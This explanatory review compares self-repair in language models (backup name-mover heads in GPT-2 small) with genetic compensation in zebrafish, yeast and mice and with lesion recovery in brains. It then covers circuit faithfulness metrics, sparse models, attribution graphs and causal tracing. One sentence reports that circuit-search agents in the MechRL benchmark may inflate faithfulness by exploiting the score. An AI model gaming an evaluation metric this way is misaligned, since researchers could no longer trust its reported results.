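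Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small developed backups because it was trained with dropout, which favors models that still work when parts are missing. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated for missing parts, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may have strengthened it in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout. However, those models use separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

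It is unclear why self-repair develops, since nobody ablates a model in ordinary use and backup components seem to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break a component by accident, so a model with backups learns more reliably.

Rushing and Nanda propose that the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and that each layer's function is to improve it. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one that does it also produces a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. On this view, the later head is doing what it would do on any text where the job was still unfinished, not using a mechanism that evolved to cope with damage.

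Some evidence supports this hypothesis. On more general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model. They also start doing so when researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads write less when researchers add the heads' own output to their input, as though the job were already done. However, Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have replacements. The hypothesis probably holds for some jobs and not others.

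The other mechanisms are easier to explain without dropout. Copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text, and the repair is a side effect. Normalisation rescales the residual stream regardless of why its norm shrank.

Models can also tolerate damaged inputs without being trained to. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on correct number sequences and found that they could often continue sequences in which some numbers had been changed or deleted. Garg and Beck treat this as a related but separate problem. The undamaged numbers still contain the pattern, which may be enough to explain the result.

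### Does single ablation understate a part's role?

Removing a component can greatly understate its contribution to the full model. The name mover heads directly contributed 2.52 of the logit difference, but removing them reduced it by only 0.28, a ninth as much. Ranking components by the damage from removing them would have placed these heads far too low and missed the backup heads that take over when they are removed.

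Ablation sometimes measures a component's contribution better than its direct effect does. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron always subtracts 0.7 of that, the pair adds 0.3 in the intact model. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.3, which is the head's correct net contribution. Ablation also correctly counts the effect of rescaling, because a head's output lengthens the residual stream and so shrinks the other components' contributions while the head is present. Single ablation understates what a component does in the intact model when another component takes over its job. It is much less clear that it does so when removing the component only stops others from counteracting it.

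By that reasoning, the loss of 0.28 understates the name movers' contribution by about 1.11, the amount the backups added, rather than by the whole gap of 2.24. This estimate is rough because some of the other 133 heads may also have acted as backups, and each group's figure includes some rescaling.

The error is tolerable for many purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that a search for a circuit only has to decide whether a component belongs in it. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they will stand out even if later layers hide much of their effect. The error is a bigger problem for borderline components, and on narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

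Researchers can check for self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with the damage from removing it. If the damage is much smaller, they can look for later components whose contributions changed and check whether each one had little effect on the answer or made it less likely before the removal. They can then remove the suspected backups together with the original component to test whether the behaviour depends on having at least one of them.

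## Compensation in organisms: mutants, knockdowns and lesions

Biologists have two main ways to learn what a gene does by disrupting it. A knockout changes the DNA so that the gene can't make a working product, while a knockdown temporarily reduces the amount of product without changing the DNA. In zebrafish, knockouts have often done much less damage than knockdowns, even though losing the product completely should do at least as much damage as having less of it.

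### A mutant fish that looks normal

Many zebrafish knockdowns use a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that binds to a gene's messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy of the gene that ribosomes read to make protein. Most morpholinos block the ribosomes. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, studied *egfl7*, a gene active in the cells that line blood vessels. Embryos injected with a morpholino against *egfl7* develop severe vascular defects. The team then made mutants by deleting four letters of the gene, which garbled the rest of its code. The mutants grew into fertile adults with no obvious defects other than a brain haemorrhage in fewer than 5% of them.

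The morpholino might have been toxic, so Rossi and colleagues also injected it into mutants. These fish have no working *egfl7* for the morpholino to block, so any damage in them must be a side effect. The researchers crossed parents that each carried one faulty copy, injected the offspring and picked out 32 embryos with damaged vessels. If the morpholino harmed all embryos equally, about 8 of the 32 would have been mutants, but only 3 were. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 damaged embryos was a mutant. A different kind of knockdown, which interferes with copying the gene into mRNA, also damaged the vessels, even though it lowered the mRNA by only about 60%.

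So the mutants apparently had some protection that the knockdown fish lacked. Among more than 6,000 proteins, only Emilin3a differed significantly between mutants and normal embryos. It shares an important section with the Egfl7 protein and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. The mRNA of three *emilin* genes rose in the mutants but in neither kind of knockdown. When Rossi and colleagues injected *emilin* mRNA along with the morpholino, it prevented the circulatory defects in a significant proportion of embryos.

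That rescue shows that extra Emilin can make up for missing Egfl7, but not that the mutants depend on it. Testing whether they do requires removing the substitute too. *Genotype to Phenotype* (Salanga and Salanga, 2021) reviews such a test in zebrafish. Fish with a mutation in *bag3* had normal hearts and muscles and made more mRNA from a related gene, *bag2*. When researchers knocked down *bag2* in these mutants, the fish developed the heart defects already known from *bag3* knockdowns. Removing a language model's name movers together with their backups is the same kind of test.

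### Side effects or compensation

Mutants often lack the defects seen when the same gene is knocked down with a morpholino. Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, made zebrafish mutants for more than 20 genes, and the mutants for ten of those genes lacked the defects that others had reported with morpholinos. They also compared published morpholino results with a large public collection of mutants and found that about 80% of the reported defects did not appear in the mutants.

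They recommended treating the mutant as the standard for what a gene does, and using a morpholino only after it has reproduced the mutant's defects. This is sensible if most of the mismatches are side effects of the morpholino. If many are due to compensation in the mutant, following this advice will make important genes look dispensable. The 80% figure can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict defects in the knockdown that are absent in the mutant.

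Morpholinos do have side effects. In Rossi's experiments, two to four times the usual dose switched on *p53*, a gene whose activity is a recognised warning of them. In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, Law and Sargent (2014) retracted their earlier conclusion about the gene *pak4* after finding that mutants were normal and fertile. They judged the defects seen with their morpholino to be spurious, even though it had passed a respected control in which adding the gene's mRNA back repairs the damage. Salanga and Salanga think that genes dismissed in this way deserve another look now that compensation is better understood.

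Injecting the morpholino into mutants is a good but imperfect test of side effects, because a mutant that makes extra Emilin may have sturdier vessels, which could also protect it from a side effect. Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020), in *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes*, avoid this problem by altering the DNA corresponding to the morpholino's binding site, in a part of the gene that doesn't code for protein. The gene should still work, so the fish has nothing to compensate for, but the morpholino can no longer bind there. Any defect it still causes is a side effect.

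### What sets off the compensation

Some compensation is a direct response to the loss of a protein. In *Genetic compensation* (2017), El-Brolosy and Stainier give the example of mice without the gene *Rpl22*. Its protein normally represses a closely related gene, so without it the related gene becomes more active and compensates for the loss. A knockdown should have the same effect, since it also depletes the protein. In humans and mice, both knockouts and knockdowns of *HDAC-1* do raise the activity of the related gene *HDAC-2*.

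This can't be what happened with *egfl7*, because the knockdowns removed the protein without raising the *emilin* genes. Biologists call the other process transcriptional adaptation, and several experiments suggest that it begins when the cell destroys faulty mRNA. Salanga and Salanga describe zebrafish mutants missing a whole gene or the switch that turns it on. These fish made no faulty mRNA, and the related genes stayed at their normal level. Disabling *upf1*, a gene needed to break down faulty mRNA, also prevented the response. Supplying mutants with normal mRNA didn't prevent it, although this should have replaced the missing protein.

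Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, separated mRNA decay from protein loss more directly. They used an enzyme to cut the mRNA of *Actg1*, a mouse gene for one form of the structural protein actin. After 14 hours, the mRNA had fallen but the protein level had not visibly changed, and a related gene, *Actg2*, was already more active. They also added a self-cutting piece of RNA to *Actg1*. This raised *Actg2* activity too. A version disabled by changing a single letter left *Actg1* mRNA intact.

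Knockouts and knockdowns therefore don't differ consistently in whether they trigger adaptation. Knocking out a gene by deleting all of it triggers little or no adaptation, but knocking it down by cutting its mRNA does. Morpholinos usually leave the mRNA in place, which explains why they don't trigger adaptation. Small interfering RNAs can also destroy mRNA, yet El-Brolosy and Stainier list several experiments in which they caused defects that the corresponding mutants lacked. In one, mouse cells with a mutation in the gene *Azi1* grew normal cilia and were resistant to the small interfering RNA that reduced cilia in other cells.

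Xie and colleagues cite a competing account from another group, which found a zebrafish case that needed the protein Upf3a but not Upf1. That group attributes the response to Upf3a binding faulty mRNA that is still intact. Cutting normal mRNA bypasses that step, so the cutting experiment is good evidence that decay can be enough. However, Xie and colleagues cautiously call the result "TA-like" because the DNA around *Actg2* became more accessible in their mutants but not in the cells where they had cut the RNA.

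### From a fragment to an active gene

El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, investigated how the pieces of mRNA affect the right gene. They used mouse cells with an *Actg1* mutation that makes its mRNA unstable, and first gave the cells a working copy of *Actg1* so that a shortage of the protein couldn't affect the result. Then they disabled genes across the genome and measured *Actg2*. Among RNA-binding proteins, ILF3 had the largest effect when lost. Without it, *Actg2* fell in the mutant cells but not in normal ones. The faulty mRNA still broke down as before, so ILF3 must act after the decay.

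In a test of overlapping pieces of the *Actg1* mRNA, each 237 letters long and starting one letter after the last, the pieces that raised *Actg2* shared a stretch of 75 letters. Putting an RNA copy of that stretch into normal cells was enough to raise *Actg2*, provided the cells had ILF3. The stretch includes 20 consecutive letters that match *Actg2* exactly, and changing a few of them eliminated the effect.

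El-Brolosy and colleagues propose this sequence of events:

1. A mutation makes an mRNA faulty, for example by introducing a stop signal too early.
2. The cell's quality control breaks the mRNA into fragments.
3. ILF3 binds some of the fragments, which enter the nucleus.
4. A fragment pairs with RNA that the cell has copied from the opposite strand of a gene with a similar sequence.
5. ILF3, now beside that gene, recruits proteins that make the cell copy it more.

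The evidence for the last two steps is good but partly indirect. When El-Brolosy and colleagues attached ILF3 to a protein that carried it to the opposite-strand RNA, *Actg2* expression rose. But destroying that RNA also raised *Actg2* expression, even without ILF3. The RNA may normally repress the gene, so a fragment that pairs with it could remove that repression as well as bring ILF3.

In this process, the cell selects genes by how closely their sequences match the fragments, not by what the genes do. The process compensates for the mutation only if a selected gene can do a similar job to the mutated one. Related genes often can, because they descend from the same ancestral gene.

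It is less clear how general transcriptional adaptation is. El-Brolosy and colleagues compared mutations with knockdowns for 84 genes in human leukaemia cells and found 754 pairs in which disrupting one gene raised the activity of another mainly when the disruption was a mutation. Most of the second genes in these pairs became less active without ILF3. However, in 2,559 pairs the knockdown raised the second gene's activity more than the mutation did. A rise in a related gene's activity is therefore weak evidence of transcriptional adaptation unless the experimenter has also tried a knockdown that leaves no decaying mRNA.

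### Wild yeast

Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, looked for transcriptional adaptation in 282 wild strains of baker's yeast. Each strain has two copies of every gene. The study covered 2,863 cases, in 598 genes, where one copy was normal and the other had a mutation that should cut its protein short. The faulty copies contributed less than their share of the mRNA, as expected if the cells were destroying the mRNA from those copies.

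Transcriptional adaptation should then have made the normal copy or related genes more active. Instead, the typical normal copy was about 8% less active than the same gene in other strains, and related genes were also slightly less active. Randomly chosen genes showed a smaller drop. Among the quarter of genes whose activity varies least between strains, the normal copy was 2.7% more active than expected. Only 8 cases in the survey showed both clear mRNA decay and at least a doubling of the normal copy's activity.

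Yeast may lack the machinery for this compensation. It has no ILF3, and it degrades faulty mRNA progressively from one end, whereas animal cells first cut it in the middle, so yeast may leave no fragments that last long enough to trigger compensation. Marszałek and colleagues also suggest that losing one copy of most genes does too little harm for evolution to favour compensation, and that mutations of this kind survive mainly in genes the strain can do without.

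The survey is strong evidence that yeast doesn't respond this way to most truncating mutations, though it left out genes with low activity and could have missed responses in them. Cells with a normal copy may also have had little to compensate for, but that shouldn't matter much if decay triggers the response. Rossi and colleagues saw the activity of the *emilin* genes rise in fish with only one faulty copy of *egfl7*.

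### Sudden silence and permanent damage in the brain

Brain researchers also compare temporary and permanent removal. They can destroy an area and test the animal after it recovers, or switch the area off for seconds or hours. Temporary removal gives the rest of the brain less time to reorganise, so it should be less likely to understate the area's importance. However, it can make the area look more important than it is.

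In 2015 Otchy and colleagues reported that suddenly inactivating certain brain areas in rats and songbirds disrupted learned behaviour that survived, or soon recovered, after permanent lesions. According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025), silencing one forebrain area in the songbirds had upset the activity of a second area downstream. After a lesion, the song came back once the second area had readjusted, although the first was still missing.

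A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a downstream neuron fires when its total input exceeds 7. It receives a song signal that is either 0 or 4, plus a steady input of 5 from another area. The total is 5 or 9, so the neuron fires only when the signal is on. If an experimenter silences the other area, the total is 0 or 4 and the neuron never fires. If its threshold then drifts down to 2, it again fires only when the signal is on. The other area's input was necessary for firing until the threshold dropped, but it never carried information about the song.

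Researchers call such an area permissive, and they call an area instructive if it supplies information for the task. A permanent lesion can distinguish the two only if no other area learns to do the same job. If the animal recovers, either the area was permissive and the brain has rebalanced, or it was instructive and another area has learned its job.

Quintana and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in mice trained to detect faint patterns. Destroying the primary visual cortex made the mice much worse at the task, and they recovered much of the ability, but not all of it, over the next week or so. Even the lasting loss may not have come only from the missing cortex, because the lesion had also killed many neurons in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes.

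They then used light to silence the visual cortex in three stages. First they silenced it on a third of the trials, and the mice did badly on those trials. Next they kept it silenced throughout every session, about an hour each, for six days. By the first full day the mice performed about as well as they had with the light off. Finally they went back to silencing it on a third of the trials, and the mice did badly again.

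Sudden silencing still mattered in the last stage, which it should not have if the recovery had come from a rebalanced downstream area. The mice also didn't start each day of the middle stage badly, as they should have if the rebalancing wore off between sessions. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task and can switch to another route when it is unavailable. The light reduced activity in the visual cortex by only about 80%, so the mice may also have learned to use what was left. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because performance also recovered after the visual cortex was completely removed.

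The method of removal can matter for other reasons too. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, point out that cutting out an area often severs nerve fibres that pass through it, while some toxins kill only the neurons there, so two lesions in the same place can have different effects. The extra damage, like a morpholino's side effects, is unrelated to the intended target's function.

### Quiet cells that become active at once

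Compensation in the brain can be immediate. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues on the hippocampus, an area involved in memory for places. The researchers labelled the 6% of cells in one region that had been active while mice were in a place where they received cocaine. When they later silenced those cells, other cells that had been quiet immediately became active.

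The new cells formed a different map of the place rather than restoring the old memory, and the mice afterwards lost their preference for the place. An experimenter who saw only that the region was still active might have wrongly concluded that the new cells had taken over the silenced cells' function.

### How far language models are comparable

| Case | What starts the response | When it appears | What returns |
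|---|---|---|---|
| Backup heads in GPT-2 small | The name movers' output is missing | In the same run | All but 5% of the logit difference (with mean ablation) |
| *egfl7* mutants | Faulty mRNA decays | Within a day of fertilisation | Almost normal vessels |
| Songbird forebrain | A steady input is missing | After the downstream area readjusts | The song |
| Mouse visual cortex, silenced | The mouse has to do the task without it | By the next day | Nearly normal detection |
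| Mouse hippocampus | Active cells fall silent | At once | Activity, but not the old map |

Compensation in the hippocampus is the closest in speed to compensation in a language model. A model with fixed weights can compensate only within a single run, through components that come after the ablated one. While writing a long answer, it can also react to its own earlier words, but nothing carries over to the next conversation unless someone trains it further. An organism can change its gene activity, thresholds and habits, and a mutant has usually been doing so since it was an embryo. An ablated model has not adapted in this way before the experiment, so repeating the same experiment gives the same result.

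The backup heads are triggered more like the relative of *Rpl22* than like the genes that compensate for *egfl7*. They respond to the loss of the name movers' output, just as the relative of *Rpl22* responds to the missing protein. A transformer has no equivalent of the decaying mRNA in the *egfl7* case. Overwriting a head's output leaves no fragments, and no process strengthens other heads because their weights resemble those of the missing one.

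Zero ablation is closely analogous to the songbird result, since it can remove a constant that later layers depend on. But a model with fixed weights can't lower its thresholds over the following days, so the damage lasts as long as the ablation does. Mean ablation avoids this problem by restoring the usual constant immediately.

A morpholino can cause side effects by acting on the wrong gene, whereas an ablation changes exactly the component the researcher chose, so any side effects come from the replacement value. Researchers can also hold every later attention head at its normal output to measure the ablation's effect without compensation. Biologists can remove one or two suspected substitutes, as with *bag2*, but they can't keep everything else in a fish at its normal level of activity.

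## Running a circuit by itself and explaining a substitute model

Ablating a circuit tests whether the model needs it. Researchers also do the reverse, keeping the circuit and ablating everything else to check whether the behaviour remains. If it does, they usually call the circuit sufficient. But the circuit still receives replacement values from the ablated components, so it runs under conditions the experimenter chose.

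### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. Let *M* be the whole model and *C* the circuit. *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference when the output of every attention head outside *C* is replaced by its mean. *C* \ *K* is the circuit without the components in the set *K*.

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small for every set *K* of components in *C*.
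- Minimality: for every component *v* in *C*, there is a set *K* of other components in *C* for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to keep agreeing when the experimenter removes the same components from both. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit made of one copy is perfectly faithful. But if the experimenter removes that copy from both, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still succeeds with the other copy. Minimality allows for a set *K* because, in a circuit that contains both copies, removing a component of one copy changes nothing until the other copy is gone.

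The circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads. Its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set *K* for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total, which is a low threshold.

Completeness was the hardest test. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could try only a few. When *K* was a random subset or a whole class of heads, such as the name movers, the circuit and the model stayed close. When they built *K* one head at a time to maximize the gap between the two, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference.

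They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers. It was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone would have given no reason to include those heads. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, though the head-by-head search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Even the full circuit was only partly isolated, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place and inserted averages that still contained information about the sentence's form.

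### How the test affects the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that each tested circuits in a different way. They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit while varying the method.

One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes a head's output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges gave much higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every token position also gave lower scores than keeping the circuit's heads active only at the positions the hypothesis specifies.

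The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. The circuit by itself gave the right name a larger advantage than the whole model did, so the edges outside it must, on balance, have reduced that advantage.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing gives 5/7, or 71%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower figure for their circuit. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's logit difference was close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but differ from it on many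 prompts.

Miller and colleagues tested whether such choices can change which circuit is correct, using tiny transformers compiled from written programs rather than trained. One of them computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from the input to its attention head carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The edge therefore seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces that information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

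An earlier study tested three search methods that relied on resampling, but it counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, and all three methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to edges and left out the edges that are unnecessary under resampling, all three found the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the ablation "partly determines the task". They suggest using zero ablation to find a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to find one that covers only the choice between names.

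### What benchmarks have done about it

Later benchmarks standardise the test and report more than one number. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores circuits over a range of sizes. It uses both the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and the area between that curve and 1 (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The second measure captures mismatches that can cancel out in the first. If faithfulness is 1.3 at half of the sizes and 0.7 at the other half, the area under the curve is 1, the same as for a circuit that always matches the model, but the area between the curve and 1 is 0.3.

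*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways. It gives no faithfulness score when the model performs almost equally well on normal and corrupted inputs, because calculating the score would mean dividing by almost zero. *MechRL* (2026) trains agents to search for circuits and warns that the agents may reach high faithfulness by exploiting the score. It therefore also checks whether the circuit contains the components people had already identified, whether removing it ruins the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse.

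These checks help to reject bad circuits, but a search also needs a score that ranks better circuits higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a faithfulness score does this, using pairs of circuits of equal size. The score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. They compared it with how often the circuit gave an acceptable answer on fresh prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the intact model. For this second measure, they always used resample ablation outside the circuit. The published Mary-and-John circuit agreed with the model 99% of the time, but a published circuit for completing Python documentation did so only 34% of the time.

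Four search methods produced circuits for four well-studied tasks. Depending on the method, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even when the score also used resample ablation, but that circuit was worse by only one or two percentage points on average. Some disagreement is expected because a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer, while a large change can leave a confident answer the same.

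Zero ablation caused more serious errors. Geng and colleagues compared the known correct circuit in one artificial model with altered versions of it. The worse circuit scored better under zero ablation in 72% of these comparisons, although it agreed with the model 61 points less often on average.

They suspected that the replacement values were responsible, so they took 100 persistent errors and restored some of the signals from outside the circuits to their normal values. In 96 cases the better circuit then got the better score, including on new prompts. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking. Still, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough in 60 cases, so a few outside signals can determine which of two circuits looks more faithful.

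Geng and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit when they measured agreement, so a better result means the circuit reproduces the model's answers more closely under those conditions. The comparison doesn't establish which circuit the intact model uses.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to few others.

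They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they added a switch to every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream). They then used gradient descent to find the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed every other node at its average over the training data, which is a stricter test than using averages over sentences of the same form.

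At the same loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the information from the second to the end of the string.

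To test whether the circuits were necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated them and left the rest of the network running. Performance on the tasks collapsed, even though the circuits were a tiny fraction of the model. Few components in such a model seem able to compensate for a missing one, at least on these tasks.

The sufficiency result is less complete. The circuits were often badly calibrated after pruning, so Gao and colleagues adjusted the scale and offset of their final logits, though they say it is unclear whether this is justified. They acknowledge that the circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, replacing the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs hurt the circuits' performance much more than replacing them with averages.

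They didn't patch between matched prompts because that can miss parts of a circuit that the task depends on. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so it's impractical for OpenAI to build its main models this way. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The training also aimed to let a run start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with little change in the predictions.

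They then changed one channel in the sparse model, from its value for a double quotation mark towards its value for a single one, and applied the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the sparse model can supply directions that control the dense one, but not that the dense model computes the answer in the same way.

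### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a substitute model by replacing only the MLPs of an existing model with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is a second network trained to imitate the MLPs using millions of features, of which only a small number are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

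The best substitute for an 18-layer model, when run by itself, chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. It would match the original more often on ordinary text, because the researchers kept only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, researchers make the substitute model's output match the original's exactly. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run, and at each layer they add an error term for whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP's output is 5 and the transcoder gives 4.6, the error term is 0.4. The outputs agree by construction, so their agreement is no evidence that the two models work the same way. If someone changed an earlier feature, the error term would stay at 0.4, even though the real discrepancy might change.

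With these quantities fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear:

effect = *a* · *w*,

where *a* is the earlier feature's activation and *w* is the weight connecting it to the later one. The later feature's total input is the sum of these effects, along with those of the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and the effects as edges. The researchers remove most of the nodes, usually keeping about a tenth of them and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

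For a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, the graph showed one path from "Michael Jordan" through features for basketball, and another from the words "plays" and "sport" through features for naming a sport. When the researchers suppressed either group of features in the original model, the logit of "basketball" fell sharply but the other group was much less affected, as the graph predicted. A companion paper led by Lindsey, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the paper's finding that the same prompt in three languages activates similar circuits.

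These interventions restrict how the original model can respond. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns at their normal values, so self-repair that depends on a change in attention, as in the backup name movers, could not occur. They also typically report the range of layers where the intervention has the greatest effect.

Agreement was moderate on broader measures. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the results one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

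The graphs have several acknowledged gaps. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because it takes the attention pattern as given. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer.

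Later substitutes sometimes match the original model's outputs much better. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a substitute for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. But a substitute could match the original's outputs, even at every layer, and still use a different mechanism.

Suppose one MLP produces *b* whenever *a* is present, and a later MLP produces *c* whenever *b* is present. A cross-layer transcoder can imitate both with a single feature that responds to *a* and writes *b* at one layer and *c* at the other. Training penalises active features, so it favours one feature over two. If an experimenter deletes *b*, the original model loses *c* but the substitute model still produces it.

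*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a small Boolean logic model whose computation is known, and reports preliminary evidence of it in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case on a prompt about capital cities. In the version with a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another through several layers, but the cross-layer version left out this reinforcement.

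### Working alone and being in use

A circuit can work by itself even if the intact model doesn't rely on it. In the earlier example of a primary component P and its backup B, B alone gives an output of 1, the same as the intact model. B is therefore a perfectly faithful and minimal circuit, yet it contributes nothing while P is present.

B alone would fail the completeness test as a circuit, because removing B leaves the circuit with 0 and the model with 1. But P and B together would pass that test and meet the other two criteria. So even a perfect result on all three doesn't show which components are active in normal use. To find that out, a researcher has to measure what each component contributes while the whole model runs.

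*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a circuit can work on every test prompt and still leave out components that the model needs for unusual ones.

A more convincing test is to use the circuit to predict a mistake that the unmodified model will make. Wang and colleagues' circuit finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice, so mentioning the right name twice should make the model choose the wrong one more often. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. The circuit didn't fully explain the result, though, because some of its heads also attended to the second mention of the right name,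 which the original sentences never contained.

Gao and colleagues made a similar prediction about a sparse model that decides whether to close one bracket or two. Its circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average should become too small in a long list, and the complete model did start closing long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they also rely on an average.

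## Claims that a part is responsible for a behaviour, or that removing it removes the behaviour

Safety researchers often study a model's parts so they can act on them. They may conclude that a certain layer produces a harmful answer, that the model has no other way of producing it, or that training has removed a piece of dangerous knowledge. These are claims about the whole running model, but the evidence usually comes from intervening on one part.

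### Locating a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that if one layer of a model stores a fact, editing that layer should change the fact. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a denoising form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the representation of the subject, which makes the model lose the answer, and then restores the normal MLP outputs at one token in a few neighbouring layers. The score is

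tracing effect = (*p* restored − *p* noised) / (*p* normal − *p* noised),

where *p* is the probability of the right answer. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and noise lowered this to 0.001. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME, the fact-editing method mentioned earlier, to make the model give a false answer. They repeated the edit at nine layers and, for each one, measured the rise in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

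Tracing results were a poor guide to where editing would work best. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

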